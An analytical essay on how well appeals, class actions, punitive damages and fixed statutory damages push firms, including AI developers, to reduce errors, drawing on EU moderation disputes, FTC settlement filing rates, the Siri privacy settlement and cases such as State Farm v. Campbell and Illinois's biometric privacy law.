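The platforms reversed about 35% of those 38 million decisions. Complaints corrected only 6% of the errors if unchallenged decisions were wrong just as often, and about 31% if 5% of unchallenged decisions were wrong. A 5% error rate seems plausible for moderation, since much of it removes obvious spam. By Maynard's figures, TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users complained about, YouTube 10% and the clothing retailer SHEIN 94%. These differences could come from the accuracy of the first decision, the kind of user who complains or the company's willingness to reverse itself.

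Users who lose an internal complaint can go to one of eleven independent dispute bodies. They pay nothing, because the platform covers the fee whether it wins or loses, as Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. Yet Maynard counted only 14,989 of these disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. Making the process free for users was evidently not enough to bring in most people with a possible case.

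The fee penalizes the platform, whereas losing an appeal does not penalize an insurer. But the platform pays the fee even when its decision was right, so it gains from any drop in disputes, which it can achieve by making fewer mistakes or by making complaints harder to submit. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that people needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach Meta's tool for reporting illegal content. On 30 November the European Commission bound Meta to its promise to cut this to two clicks and to simplify challenges to its moderation decisions.

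### Whether AI help is increasing claims

A chatbot can now explain a denial letter, find the relevant rule and draft an appeal in a few minutes. This ought to help people who think claiming is too much trouble. KFF mentions this possibility for marketplace plans, but these records don't include how many people used AI to write their appeals.

The insurance appeal rate did not rise in the first two years of chatbots' spread, which suggests that AI help was not yet having a large effect. In Medicare Advantage, the rate was 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, and the increase since 2019 had happened by 2023. In marketplace plans, it was about 0.2% in 2021 and still only about 0.3% in 2024. Chatbots have improved a great deal since 2024, but insurers' published figures for 2025 omit the number of appeals, so they can't show whether the rate has risen since.

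Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that handle online disputes, received nearly 10,000 complaints in its first ten months, to August 2025, according to Courthouse News. It received 43,000 in the year to September 2026, as EconoTimes reports in *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026), so the monthly rate more than tripled. AI help may have contributed, but the centre was little known at first, and a growing number of scams gave people more to complain about.

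More complaints strengthen the incentive for reliability only if enough of the new ones are sound. According to the Commission, dispute bodies overturned 52% of the platform decisions in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. For the second half, Maynard reports 85.5%, from about four times as many cases. The two counts cover different sets of platforms, and a platform may lose partly because it failed to cooperate, but the figures show no sign that weak complaints were overwhelming the system.

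In the second half of 2025, platforms suspended users 1.65 million times for repeatedly making clearly unfounded complaints through the platforms' own complaint systems. YouTube accounted for 1.5 million of these suspensions and decided 7 million complaints in the same period. YouTube was judging complaints about its own decisions, so its total may partly reflect its strictness. But it also suggests that people will send many weak complaints when sending one takes almost no effort, and AI reduces the effort further.

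AI help can lower the success rate of appeals while still getting more wrong denials corrected. Suppose an insurer receives 100 appeals and 80 succeed. AI then doubles the number of appeals, and only 40 of the additional 100 succeed. The success rate falls from 80% to 60%, but the insurer now has to correct 120 wrong denials instead of 80. It also takes time to handle the 60 additional appeals that fail, whether or not its first decisions were accurate, much like the mismatched claims against hospitals. If there are enough of these failed appeals, the insurer may gain more from automating its replies than from improving its decisions.

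The same reasoning applies to people who use AI to sue without a lawyer. AI can reduce the legal costs that deter people from suing, but the claimant still has to prove the case. A count of lawsuits filed without a lawyer would also include those by people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and those that a judge quickly dismisses. A better test would be whether more people win or settle for a reasonable sum.

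A patient with a denial letter can ask a chatbot whether to appeal. But if UnitedHealth withheld the tool's reports, as the Lokken plaintiffs allege, the chatbot could not tell her how the tool reached its prediction.

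## Settlement records: whether class actions close the gap

An appeal helps only the person who makes it, but a class action can make a firm pay for harm to people who never complained. In the United States, class members who do nothing normally stay in the case, and its outcome binds them.

Class actions make small losses worth suing over. When Vincent and Liza Concepcion signed up for mobile phone service in 2002, their carrier charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. A share of $30.22 is too little for a lawyer to live on, but if a million customers lose $30 each, a lawyer who recovers a third of the $30 million and keeps 30% of that earns $3 million.

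A class action also needs far fewer people to notice the harm than individual claims do. Suppose each victim has a one in 100,000 chance of discovering the error and contacting a lawyer. Almost no one would then bring an individual claim, but the chance that at least one of a million victims does both is over 99.9%. For the 10,000 customers in the refund example, the chance is under 10%.

Money a firm pays to a lawyer or a charity deters it as much as money it pays to a customer, as with damages paid to the state. The share of class members who file claims therefore matters for deterrence only if it affects how much the firm pays.

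### How many class members file

The most detailed figures come from *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency. The FTC ordered seven of the largest companies that administer settlements to supply data on the ten biggest consumer cases each had handled in 2013, 2014 and 2015. This produced 149 usable settlements, most of which paid only people who filed a claim.

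In settlements that required a claim, the median filing rate was 9% of the people who received a notice. The mean weighted by number of notices was only 4%, so the largest settlements tended to have lower rates. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how many people would file claims over an error in a widely used AI product. Rates ranged from 2% or less in the bottom tenth of settlements to 34% or more in the top tenth.

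Filing rates also differed by type of notice, averaging about 10% when administrators mainly mailed a packet with a claim form, 6% for postcards and 3% for email. Postcards with a detachable claim form did about as well as packets. The packets may not have caused the higher rates, because firms that mail them may have better records or closer relationships with their customers. But many AI firms know their users only by an email address, which suggests that filing rates in their settlements would be near the bottom of this range.

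Half the settlements had a median payment of $69 or more. People were more likely to cash larger cheques, but the size of the payment had no clear relationship with the filing rate. This slightly eases the earlier concern that a damages multiplier would attract many more claims.

Some people may not file because they don't understand the notice. FTC staff showed members of an internet panel different versions of a settlement email, and only about 41% correctly understood what they had to do to get a refund. People said they were less likely to open an email whose subject line mentioned a class action.

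Filing does not guarantee payment either. Administrators approved 86% of claims, and people cashed 77% of the cheques. If those averages applied to a settlement with a 4% filing rate, fewer than 3% of the people notified would end up with any money.

The filing rates are approximate. Some people who received a notice were not eligible, which makes the rate look too low. Others filed after seeing an advertisement, without receiving a notice, which makes it look too high. The sample also favours large cases and includes only those where at least some class members received a notice directly.

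An earlier study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates financial products, reached similar results, with a median filing rate of 8% across 105 settlements. JD Supra, a legal publishing site, gives the weighted mean as 4% and reports that filing rates fell by nearly 90% when class members had to provide documents. A settlement that required a copy of the chatbot's wrong answer would probably exclude most people, even if the firm had records of the conversations.

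Newer technology settlements mostly have low rates too. In May 2026, lawyers suing Apple listed four in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). They chose these cases to compare with their own, so the list is not a random sample.

| What the case was about | Class members | Settlement | Filing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in Google and Huawei's Nexus 6P phones | 500,000 | $9.75m | 18% |
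| Cracked Apple Watch screens | 541,552 | $20m | 3.35% |
| Slowed iPhones | 90 million | $310m to $500m | 3.6% |
| Recordings by Apple's Siri | 85 million | $95m | 2.57% |

The iPhone settlement combined the two main designs. Apple's payment depended partly on how many people filed claims, but it could not fall below $310 million.

### A million people who lose $30

The table compares what a firm pays after an error costs a million customers $30 each, or $30 million in total. In the last row, the firm sends every customer a $30 cheque without asking for a form and keeps the money from any cheques that aren't cashed. When the FTC has customers' details and sends refund cheques without requiring a form, 67% of people cash them.

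| Outcome | Customers who receive money | Firm pays | Liability share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuit | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| Claims-made settlement, 4% file | 40,000 | $1.2m | 4% |
| $10m common fund, 4% file | 40,000 | $10m | 33% |
| Automatic payments, 67% cash them | 670,000 | $20.1m | 67% |

The same 40,000 people file under the claims-made settlement and the common fund, but the firm pays more than eight times as much under the fund. In the earlier scaling-law example with the slower learning rate, raising the liability share from 4% to 33% would raise the firm's spending on reliability from about 8% to 43% of what it would spend under full liability.

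The claims-made row leaves out the fees of the claimants' lawyers, which the firm often pays separately. A $3 million fee would raise the firm's total payment to $4.2 million, or 14% of the harm, and the lawyers would receive two and a half times as much as their clients.

In the common fund, the lawyers' fee comes out of the $10 million. If the lawyers take $3 million and administration costs $500,000, that leaves $6.5 million for 40,000 people. Paying each of them $30 uses only $1.2 million. The settlement can raise the payments or give the rest to a charity connected with the case, a practice called *cy pres*. Either choice preserves the firm's incentive. A clause that returned the leftover money to the firm would remove much of the fund's advantage.

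Automatic payment is best for the victims, and it could suit many AI errors because the firm often knows who received a wrong answer and how to pay them. The retailer in the refund example could match its chatbot's conversations with its sales records, but it would still have to work out which customers had wanted to return something.

All these shares assume that somebody sues. If lawyers bring a case over only one in five such errors, a $10 million fund costs the firm an average of $2 million per error, or 6.7% of the harm. The fund must also grow with the harm to give the firm a reason to reduce it. A firm that would settle for $10 million whether it misled a million people or half a million saves nothing on the settlement by misleading fewer people.

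Lawyers have little reason to bring smaller cases. If a settlement recovers 10% of the harm and the lawyers keep 30% of that, their fee is 3% of the harm. At that rate, an error would have to cause over $33 million of harm for the fee to cover $1 million of their time. They would earn $12,000 from a case over the refund chatbot's $400,000 of harm.

### Why AI errors are hard to combine in one case

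A court has to certify a class, which means accepting that one case can decide everyone's claims. The class must be large, and its members must have legal or factual questions in common. In cases about money, the common questions must also outweigh the ones that differ from person to person.

Recent privacy cases show how easily class actions can fail. In July 2026 a federal court in California refused to certify classes of people who accused the advertising company Magnite of tracking them with cookies without their consent. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Adding to the Tally* (2026) explains that they had visited different websites with different privacy policies, so the court would have had to examine what each person saw and agreed to. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the court also found individual differences in standing, the requirement that a person suing in federal court has suffered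 a real injury.

In a 2024 case about Google's advertising auctions, the court also refused to certify a class for damages, because it would have to assess each account holder's "individual, and subjective, understanding" of how Google shared data, according to Inside Class Actions' *Affirmative Defense of Consent Leads to 23(b)(3) Class Certification Denial* (2024).

Those companies collected data from everyone in much the same way, but a chatbot may give each user a different answer. Suppose it gives bad tax advice to a million people. Some ignore it, some check it with an accountant, some lose $5 and others lose $500. If the law requires each person to show that they relied on the advice and lost money, the court could face a million separate inquiries.

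Claims are easier to combine when an error affects everyone in the same way. The refund chatbot gave the same wrong time limit to 10,000 people, and each had the same contractual right to 60 days. The Lokken plaintiffs similarly rely on promises in UnitedHealth's plan documents. Laws that award a fixed sum per violation can also help, because claimants don't have to prove the size of their losses.

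Class actions can settle even when certification would be difficult. The FTC notes that most settle before a court certifies the class. The court must still certify the class for the settlement, but it no longer has to ask whether a trial would be manageable. But a firm that expects to defeat certification can offer less, so the difficulty of certification reduces *p* even in cases that end with a payment.

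Lawyers can avoid some of these problems by suing over how a firm advertised its AI. In the May 2026 motion, the plaintiffs ask a court to approve a $250 million common fund for people who bought iPhones after Apple promoted AI improvements to Siri that allegedly did not yet exist. The plaintiffs argue that every buyer overpaid. Their expert used a consumer survey to estimate the overpayment at 5.5% of the price, or about $2.26 billion for 37 million devices. The proposed fund is about 11% of that estimate.

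Even in this case, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the law was unsettled, and they were unsure whether buyers could show that they had relied on claims about AI. Apple also argued that delivering the features later in a free update would eliminate the damages.

Class actions over misleading advertising give firms a reason to advertise accurately, but not necessarily to make their AI systems reliable. A developer can reduce its liability by promising less, without improving the model. The damages also depend on how much extra buyers paid because of the advertising, so an error that costs them thousands of dollars may not increase the damages.

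### Terms of service

The Concepcions could not pursue their class action because their contract required arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court, and barred them from joining other customers' claims. California's courts had treated many such bans as unfair, but in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule. The contract did offer at least $7,500 to a customer who won more in arbitration than the company's last offer. This made an individual claim more attractive only to people who knew they had one and were willing to pursue it.

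The CFPB tried to stop financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. Congress overturned its rule in 2017, before companies had to comply.

In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers required arbitration and waived class actions, although new users could opt out of arbitration within 30 days. Anthropic's consumer terms that year instead sent disputes to courts in San Francisco. Both companies capped their liability at $100 or the user's payments over a set period, whichever was greater. The period was the previous 12 months for OpenAI and the previous six for Anthropic.

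The class-action waiver mainly protects a developer from small claims, because a person with a large loss may still find it worthwhile to sue alone. Large claims are mainly limited by the cap, under which a user who lost $50,000 by following bad advice might recover only $100. The cap makes no difference to a user who lost $30. Courts do not enforce every cap, particularly when someone suffers a physical injury, but a cap can still discourage people and their lawyers from suing.

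These terms generally bind only people who agreed to them. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's software has usually made no contract with the software's developer, so the developer's waiver does not stop her from joining a class action. She may still have trouble finding a legal claim against the developer, especially if her loss is purely financial.

### Mass arbitration and bulk claims

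Claimants' lawyers have found a way to use arbitration clauses against the firms that wrote them. In mass arbitration, they recruit thousands of customers and file a separate case for each. Many firms had promised to pay most of the fees, expecting only a few cases.

Arbitration fees can far exceed the sums in dispute. Suppose lawyers recruit 10,000 of the million people who lost $30, and the firm owes $1,500 in fees for each case. The claims total $300,000, but the firm owes $15 million in fees, half of all the harm it caused, before an arbitrator has decided anything. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 of its couriers, and the fees came to about $9.5 million. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after lawyers filed about 75,000 demands, mainly for owners of its Echo speakers who said the devices had recorded them without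 permission.

The pressure from these fees is a poor measure of harm because the firm owes them whether or not the claims are sound. Platforms similarly pay for every content moderation dispute sent to independent review. A larger error adds to the pressure only if it helps lawyers recruit more clients.

Firms and arbitration providers have also weakened the tactic. OpenAI's 2025 terms let the arbitration provider group similar cases into batches of up to 50 if the same lawyers filed at least 25 such cases. The American Arbitration Association, a major provider, introduced a flat initial fee for mass filings in 2024.

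Outside competition law, the UK has no general equivalent of the American class action and relies more on claims that people actively join. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked, because compensation would require proof of each person's damage. Law firms and claims management companies instead advertise for clients and submit thousands of similar claims.

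In October 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,247 adults in England and Wales for the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *High-volume consumer claims*. It found that 21% had made a bulk claim of this kind in the past five years, most often over cars, such as for hidden commissions on car loans. About 26% thought there was a type of claim they could have made but didn't.

Both figures are shares of all adults, so they are not comparable with the 4% filing rate. They suggest that claims become common when people learn from news and advertising that they may have lost money. Even so, when people believed they could have made a claim but did not, it was most often over a data breach. The loss from a data breach, like the loss from many AI errors, can be hard to see.

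More than half of claimants in bulk claims had some difficulty, most often delay, and 11% faced unexpected fees. Among those who used a law firm or claims management company, only 21% said it had told them what the claim would cost. Some people did not realise that filling in an online form had started a claim. Deducting fees from compensation doesn't change what the defendant pays, but it may make people less willing to claim next time.

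### Siri and Google Assistant

The closest available example of a class action over a technical error by a widely used AI product involves voice assistants. Siri is supposed to record a request only after it hears a phrase such as "Hey Siri". Sometimes it mistakes another sound for the phrase, an error called a false accept, and records a private conversation.

In July 2019 a whistleblower revealed that contractors were listening to some of these recordings. They transcribed the audio to help improve Siri's speech recognition, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey Dannenberg, a law firm that led the case. Some of the alleged harm therefore came from work to make Siri more accurate.

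Users sued Apple in August 2019. They also alleged that it shared recordings with advertisers. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed in December 2024 to pay $95 million. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement and ruled that none of the money could go back to Apple.

About 85 million people were potentially in the class for Apple's Siri settlement. Levine's *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026) reports that administrators sent more than 138 million emails and roughly 2.19 million people filed claims, which is the 2.57% in the table of technology settlements. People could claim for up to five devices, and CBS News' *Got a bank deposit from "Lopez Voice Assistant"?* reports payments of about $8 per device, or $40 at most.

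The filing rate does not measure the share of harmed people who claimed. Claimants had to swear that Siri had activated by mistake during a private conversation, but many owners could not know whether it had. Others may never have been recorded. Because the settlement was a common fund, neither problem reduced what Apple paid.

That bill was about $1.12 per potential class member. *Plaintiffs' Counsel's Notice of Motion and Motion for Attorneys' Fees and Expenses* (2025) puts the fund at about 10% of the damages the class might have recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated Apple's possible liability at trial at $1.5 billion, which would make the fund about 6% of that amount. Neither percentage is necessarily the liability share, because damages under wiretapping laws can differ greatly from the harm people suffered.

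Fortune also contrasts the settlement with the $705 billion in profit that Apple had made since September 2014. This shows that Apple could easily afford to pay, but whether it had enough reason to reduce false activations depends on how the expected payments compared with the cost of reducing them.

The settlement did little to change the product. Apple agreed to delete recordings from before October 2019 and to explain on a web page how users could opt in to sharing audio for improving Siri. The terms the lawyers describe include no limit on false activations. Apple had made a more important change in 2019, when it suspended the contractors' reviews soon after the press reports and later resumed reviewing recordings only for users who opted in. It announced the suspension before the lawsuit began, so publicity was probably the more immediate cause, although Apple may also have expected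 to be sued.

Missing records made the case against Apple harder to prove. The company had deleted recordings and transcripts that the plaintiffs wanted, and in May 2024 a magistrate judge ruled that it should have kept relevant evidence. She barred Apple from using the gaps to its advantage. Settlement talks began that summer, around the time Apple asked for the ruling to be set aside. If developers could benefit from deleting chat logs after someone sued, class actions over AI errors would be much weaker.

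Google faced a similar case over false accepts by Google Assistant and also denied wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). In December 2023, the court had refused to certify claims like those against Apple. Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation* put the class at 30 million people in 2025, so the $68 million settlement comes to about $2.27 per person if it covers the same group. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in March 2026, and the plaintiffs asked for final approval in August, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs seek final approval for $68m Google Assistant privacy settlement* (2026).

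### Whether class actions deter firms or mainly pay lawyers

Critics of class actions can point to where the money went in *Lopez*. The lawyers received $28.5 million, 1.62 times what their usual hourly rates would have paid. Their fees, administration and expenses took about 37% of the fund. The average claimant received about $27, and some 83 million potential class members got nothing. JD Supra argues that such low filing rates are evidence that consumers do better in arbitration.

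This criticism is largely right about compensation but much weaker about deterrence, since Apple paid $95 million regardless of how the court divided it. The lawyers worked for nearly six years with no guarantee of payment, and few would do so without the prospect of a large fee. Arbitration may give more to each person who wins, but a firm has little to fear from it if customers hardly ever use it.

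A more serious concern for deterrence is that the lawyers' interests can lead them to settle for too little. Suppose a class has a 20% chance of winning $950 million at trial, and its lawyers would keep 30%. On average the trial is worth $190 million, of which the lawyers would get $57 million. But they would probably get nothing after years of further unpaid work. They may prefer a guaranteed fee of $28.5 million from a $95 million settlement, even though the firm then pays only half its expected loss at trial.

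Claims-made settlements make this easier to hide. If a 25% fee were based on the full $30 million available to the million customers, the lawyers would receive $7.5 million, while the customers who filed would receive only $1.2 million. American courts have become stricter about such fees. In *Lowery v. Rhapsody* (2023), a federal appeals court threw out a $1.7 million fee because class members had received only about $53,000. Tying fees to what class members receive gives lawyers a reason to seek simpler claim forms or automatic payments, which would also increase what the firm pays under a claims-made settlement.

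Judges also look for signs that the lawyers and the defendant have helped each other at the class's expense. These include a promise by the defendant not to contest the fee, and a clause under which any part of the fee the judge refuses to award goes back to the defendant instead of to the class. According to the May 2026 motion, Apple's $250 million settlement has neither.

Firms may also settle weak cases, because even a small chance of losing a billion dollars is expensive. If careful and careless firms settle for similar amounts, class actions work like a tax on having many customers and do little to improve reliability. Good records could help distinguish careful firms from careless ones. If an AI firm can show how often its system made the error and whom it affected, both sides have a reason to base the settlement on the harm.

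## Court awards and statutes: how large damages multipliers are in practice

Under the 1/*p* rule, damages should be 25 times the loss at a liability share of 4%, and about 65 times at the 1.5% claim rate of New York's negligently injured patients. American law has two main ways to make a firm pay more than the loss. A jury can add punitive damages to compensation, and a legislature can fix a sum per violation. Courts rarely approve anything close to 25 times the loss, but some statutes allow far more.

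### The Supreme Court's limits

The leading case began in Utah in 1981, when Curtis Campbell caused a car crash that killed one man and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, turned down offers to settle for the $50,000 his policy covered, assured him that his assets were safe, and lost at trial. It at first refused to pay the $135,849 of the judgment that exceeded the policy limit, and its lawyer told the Campbells they might want to put for-sale signs on their property. They sued State Farm and were awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

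Utah's highest court upheld the $145 million partly on the economists' reasoning, saying that State Farm had acted so secretively that it would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) as having little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered. It found the award so excessive that it violated constitutional due process, and wrote that few awards well above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be lawful. Two leading theorists of damages multipliers had filed briefs in the case, Polinsky for reversing the award and Hylton for upholding it.

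The ratio counts only punitive damages, so at nine to one the firm pays ten times the loss. For each multiple, the table shows the lowest liability share at which damages would still cover all the harm.

| Ratio of punitive damages to compensation | Total payment as a multiple of the loss | Lowest liability share it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 9 to 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 24 to 1 | 25 | 4% |
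| 145 to 1 (*State Farm*, struck down) | 146 | 0.7% |

When compensatory damages are already substantial, a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages may be the most the Constitution allows. The U.S. Supreme Court left room for higher ratios when outrageous conduct causes only a small financial loss, and suggested that they might also be necessary when an injury is hard to detect. Many AI errors are hard to detect, but few involve outrageous conduct.

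The limit would matter less if courts routinely multiplied damages. In the earlier scaling-law example, with a liability share of 4%, damages of ten times the loss in every successful case would remove about 90% of the avoidable cost.

Four years later, in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court objected to the reasoning behind the multiplier. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about how many other people in Oregon had shared her husband's fate. The justices ruled five to four that a jury may not punish a firm for injuring people outside the case. They reasoned that the firm has no chance to answer those people's claims, for instance by showing that a particular smoker knew the danger, and that the jury would have to guess how many victims there were and how badly they suffered.

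If 400 of the 10,000 refund customers collect damages, a damages multiplier of 25 makes the retailer pay for the other 9,600 too. The retailer's chat logs might show how many customers received the wrong answer, but it still couldn't argue that particular customers had never wanted a refund. A class action avoids this problem by making those customers part of the case.

A jury may still consider harm to others when judging how reprehensible the firm's conduct was, which makes the rule hard to enforce. Oregon's courts again upheld the $79.5 million award, on other grounds, and the U.S. Supreme Court let it stand in 2009.

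### How often claimants receive punitive damages

The most detailed national figures are more than twenty years old. Cohen and Harbacek (2011), in *Punitive Damage Awards in State Courts, 2005*, estimated that plaintiffs won 14,359 tort and contract trials in 2005 and received punitive damages in 700 of them, or 5%. The median punitive award was $64,000. In 76% of the cases where plaintiffs received both punitive and compensatory damages, the punitive award was at most three times the compensatory award. The ratio was above ten to one in only 8% of the trials with punitive damages.

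This is partly because few plaintiffs ask for punitive damages. Using the same survey, Eisenberg, Heise and colleagues found that plaintiffs had sought them in only about 10% of the trials they won. Cohen and Harbacek found that plaintiffs who asked and won their case received them 30% of the time. A firm that has behaved badly therefore faces a risk well above 5%.

For ordinary carelessness, punitive damages add little incentive. If one successful claimant in twenty receives punitive damages of three times her loss, the average multiplier is 1.15. In the scaling-law example, that removes only about 8% of the avoidable cost. The rarity of punitive damages weakens them more than the single-digit limit does. But these figures cover only the 3% of cases that ended in a trial, and firms may settle other cases for more because they fear a punitive award.

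Most AI errors would not qualify for punitive damages. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that a claimant normally has to prove malice or recklessness, which he compares to "really bad negligence". American courts also generally refuse punitive damages for breach of contract unless the conduct is also a tort, such as fraud. The refund customers would therefore probably receive only $40 each.

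The availability and size of punitive damages also depend on where the case is heard. Nebraska does not allow them, and New Hampshire, Washington, Massachusetts and Louisiana allow them only where a statute provides for them. Many other states cap them. English courts award them only in a few situations, including when a defendant calculated that its wrongdoing would earn more than it would have to pay in compensation. That could describe a firm that counts on its customers not to claim, if a claimant could prove that the firm made this calculation.

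### A motel with bedbugs

Six months after *State Farm*, a federal appeals court approved a multiplier as large as the theory often requires. Richard Posner, a judge known for applying economics to law, wrote the opinion in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc.* (2003). Bedbugs had bitten a brother and sister staying at a Motel 6 in Chicago. The motel's exterminator had found the insects in 1998 and offered to spray every room for $500, but the motel refused. As the infestation spread, managers told desk clerks to call the bedbugs "ticks" and kept renting rooms that the motel had marked as not for rent until treated. The plaintiffs got one of those rooms on a night when guests filled 190 of the 191 rooms.

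The jury awarded each of the two plaintiffs $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 37.2 to 1. The motel argued that anything over $20,000 each in punitive damages was unconstitutional. Posner replied that the Supreme Court had not set a fixed ratio, and that the motel may have profited by concealing the problem. If a wrongdoer is caught only half the time, he wrote, it should pay twice as much when it is caught. He added that the motel's proposed limit would have made the whole case worth $50,000, and that few lawyers would take such a case for the usual share of 33% to 40% against a company that fights every point.

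The jury did not base the award on an estimate of how many bitten guests sue. Posner called the exact figure arbitrary and noted that $191,000 per guest equals $1,000 for each of the motel's rooms. If the jury was punishing the motel for harming guests in the other rooms, the Supreme Court has since barred that in *Philip Morris*.

Compensation alone would have come to $10,000, twenty times the $500 price of spraying. Ignoring refunds and lost business, the motel could expect to save money by refusing to spray only if it thought the chance of such a lawsuit was below one in twenty. By 2000, getting rid of the insects may have required closing the motel, in which case a larger penalty would have been needed to make closing worthwhile.

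The motel owed punitive damages because it knew about the bedbugs. A retailer would be in a similar position if it saw in its logs that its chatbot was misstating the return period, turned down a cheap repair and told staff to deny the problem. If it never checked its logs, it would probably owe only the refunds. Even a known infestation does not always lead to punitive damages. Horvitz & Levy's *A New York Court Holds No Punitive Damages for Bedbugs* (2008) describes a trial judge who refused to allow them against a Manhattan hotel on the ground that the insects were merely a nuisance.

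### Sums that a statute fixes in advance

Statutory damages avoid most of these obstacles, because the claimant does not have to prove malice or the size of her loss. Suppose a law gives each victim $1,000 or her actual loss, whichever is greater. A customer who lost $40 receives 25 times her loss, one who lost $500 receives twice her loss, and one who lost $5,000 receives only her actual loss. The multiplier is largest for small losses, which people are often least likely to claim.

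Legislatures also have more constitutional freedom than juries. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty against a railway that had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents, about 114 times the loss. It reasoned that a legislature may set the penalty according to the wrong done to the public. But large totals can still raise constitutional problems. In 2022 a federal appeals court told a trial judge to reconsider whether $925 million was unconstitutionally large for 1.85 million unlawful robocalls, even though the statute set damages at $500 per call.

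Totals like that arise when a class action collects a fixed sum for every member. Suppose the law gave each misled refund customer $1,000. If the 400 who complained all collected, the retailer would pay $400,000, which equals the harm it caused. If a class action collected for all 10,000, the retailer would pay $10 million, or 25 times the harm. The fixed sum makes up for customers who don't claim, but the class action collects for those customers too.

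### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires firms to get people's consent before collecting data such as fingerprints and face scans. Under *740 ILCS 14/20*, a claimant can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are greater, plus lawyers' fees. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that people can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself.

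In 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement with Facebook over software that recognised faces in users' photos. That was about $94 for each of the roughly 6.9 million class members, less than a tenth of the law's $1,000 minimum. About 22% of them filed claims, compared with 4% in a typical large consumer settlement. In 2022 a jury found that the railway BNSF had violated the law 45,600 times by taking truck drivers' fingerprints, and the judge set damages at $228 million. He later ruled that the law permitted smaller awards and that a jury should choose the amount. BNSF then settled for $75 million.

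Some firms changed their practices. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021 and promised to delete more than a billion people's face data. It was also under pressure from regulators and the public, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason. In 2022 the facial recognition company Clearview AI settled a lawsuit under the Illinois law by agreeing not to give most private businesses in the United States access to its database. Sony kept its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, out of Illinois.

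These changes concern consent and have little to do with accuracy. A firm can comply with the Illinois law by getting signed consent, and it owes nothing extra if its software mistakes one person for another. Fixed sums give firms a strong reason to do what the statute requires but little reason to do more.

The clearest case of excessive damages came in 2023, when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the hamburger chain White Castle, holding that each fingerprint scan was a separate violation. An employee who clocks in and out by fingerprint makes about 500 scans a year. At the lower rate of $1,000 per violation, those scans are worth $500,000 in damages, though she may have no measurable financial loss. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. Many businesses considered such penalties excessively harsh, according to the law firm Benesch.

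But a firm that knew about the law could avoid the penalty for the small cost of a consent form. Better evidence of overdeterrence is a firm that withdraws a useful product, as Sony did, for fear that a small paperwork mistake could cost it millions.

Illinois amended the law in August 2024 so that a firm that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation. The employee's minimum falls from $500,000 a year to $1,000 in total. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied this limit to lawsuits already pending when the state passed it (Inside Privacy, *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*). Lower federal courts had all ruled that the limit did not apply to those lawsuits, according to Smith Gambrell Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), which puts the consequences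 for employers in the billions.

Vedder Price's *BIPA Bellwether Seventh Circuit Finds Damages Limitation Retroactive* (2026) adds that the decision strengthens the argument that courts may award less than the fixed sum. That discretion would help prevent absurd totals, but it would also make the cost of a violation harder for a firm to predict, and predictability is one of the main advantages of fixing the sum in advance.

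### Fixed sums for AI

California applied the same method to companion chatbots in Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. At least every three hours, they must also remind any user they know is a minor to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees.

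The California law is narrower than the Illinois one because it requires an injury. But it leaves unclear what counts as one violation, so litigants could dispute whether each message counts separately, as they did with scans under the Illinois law. The California law also excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so the refund customers could not sue under it.

An older federal law that covers some AI phone calls gives people $500 for each unlawful call that uses an artificial voice, and up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission declared that AI-generated voices count as artificial, but a 2025 Supreme Court decision allows judges to disagree with the agency's interpretation.

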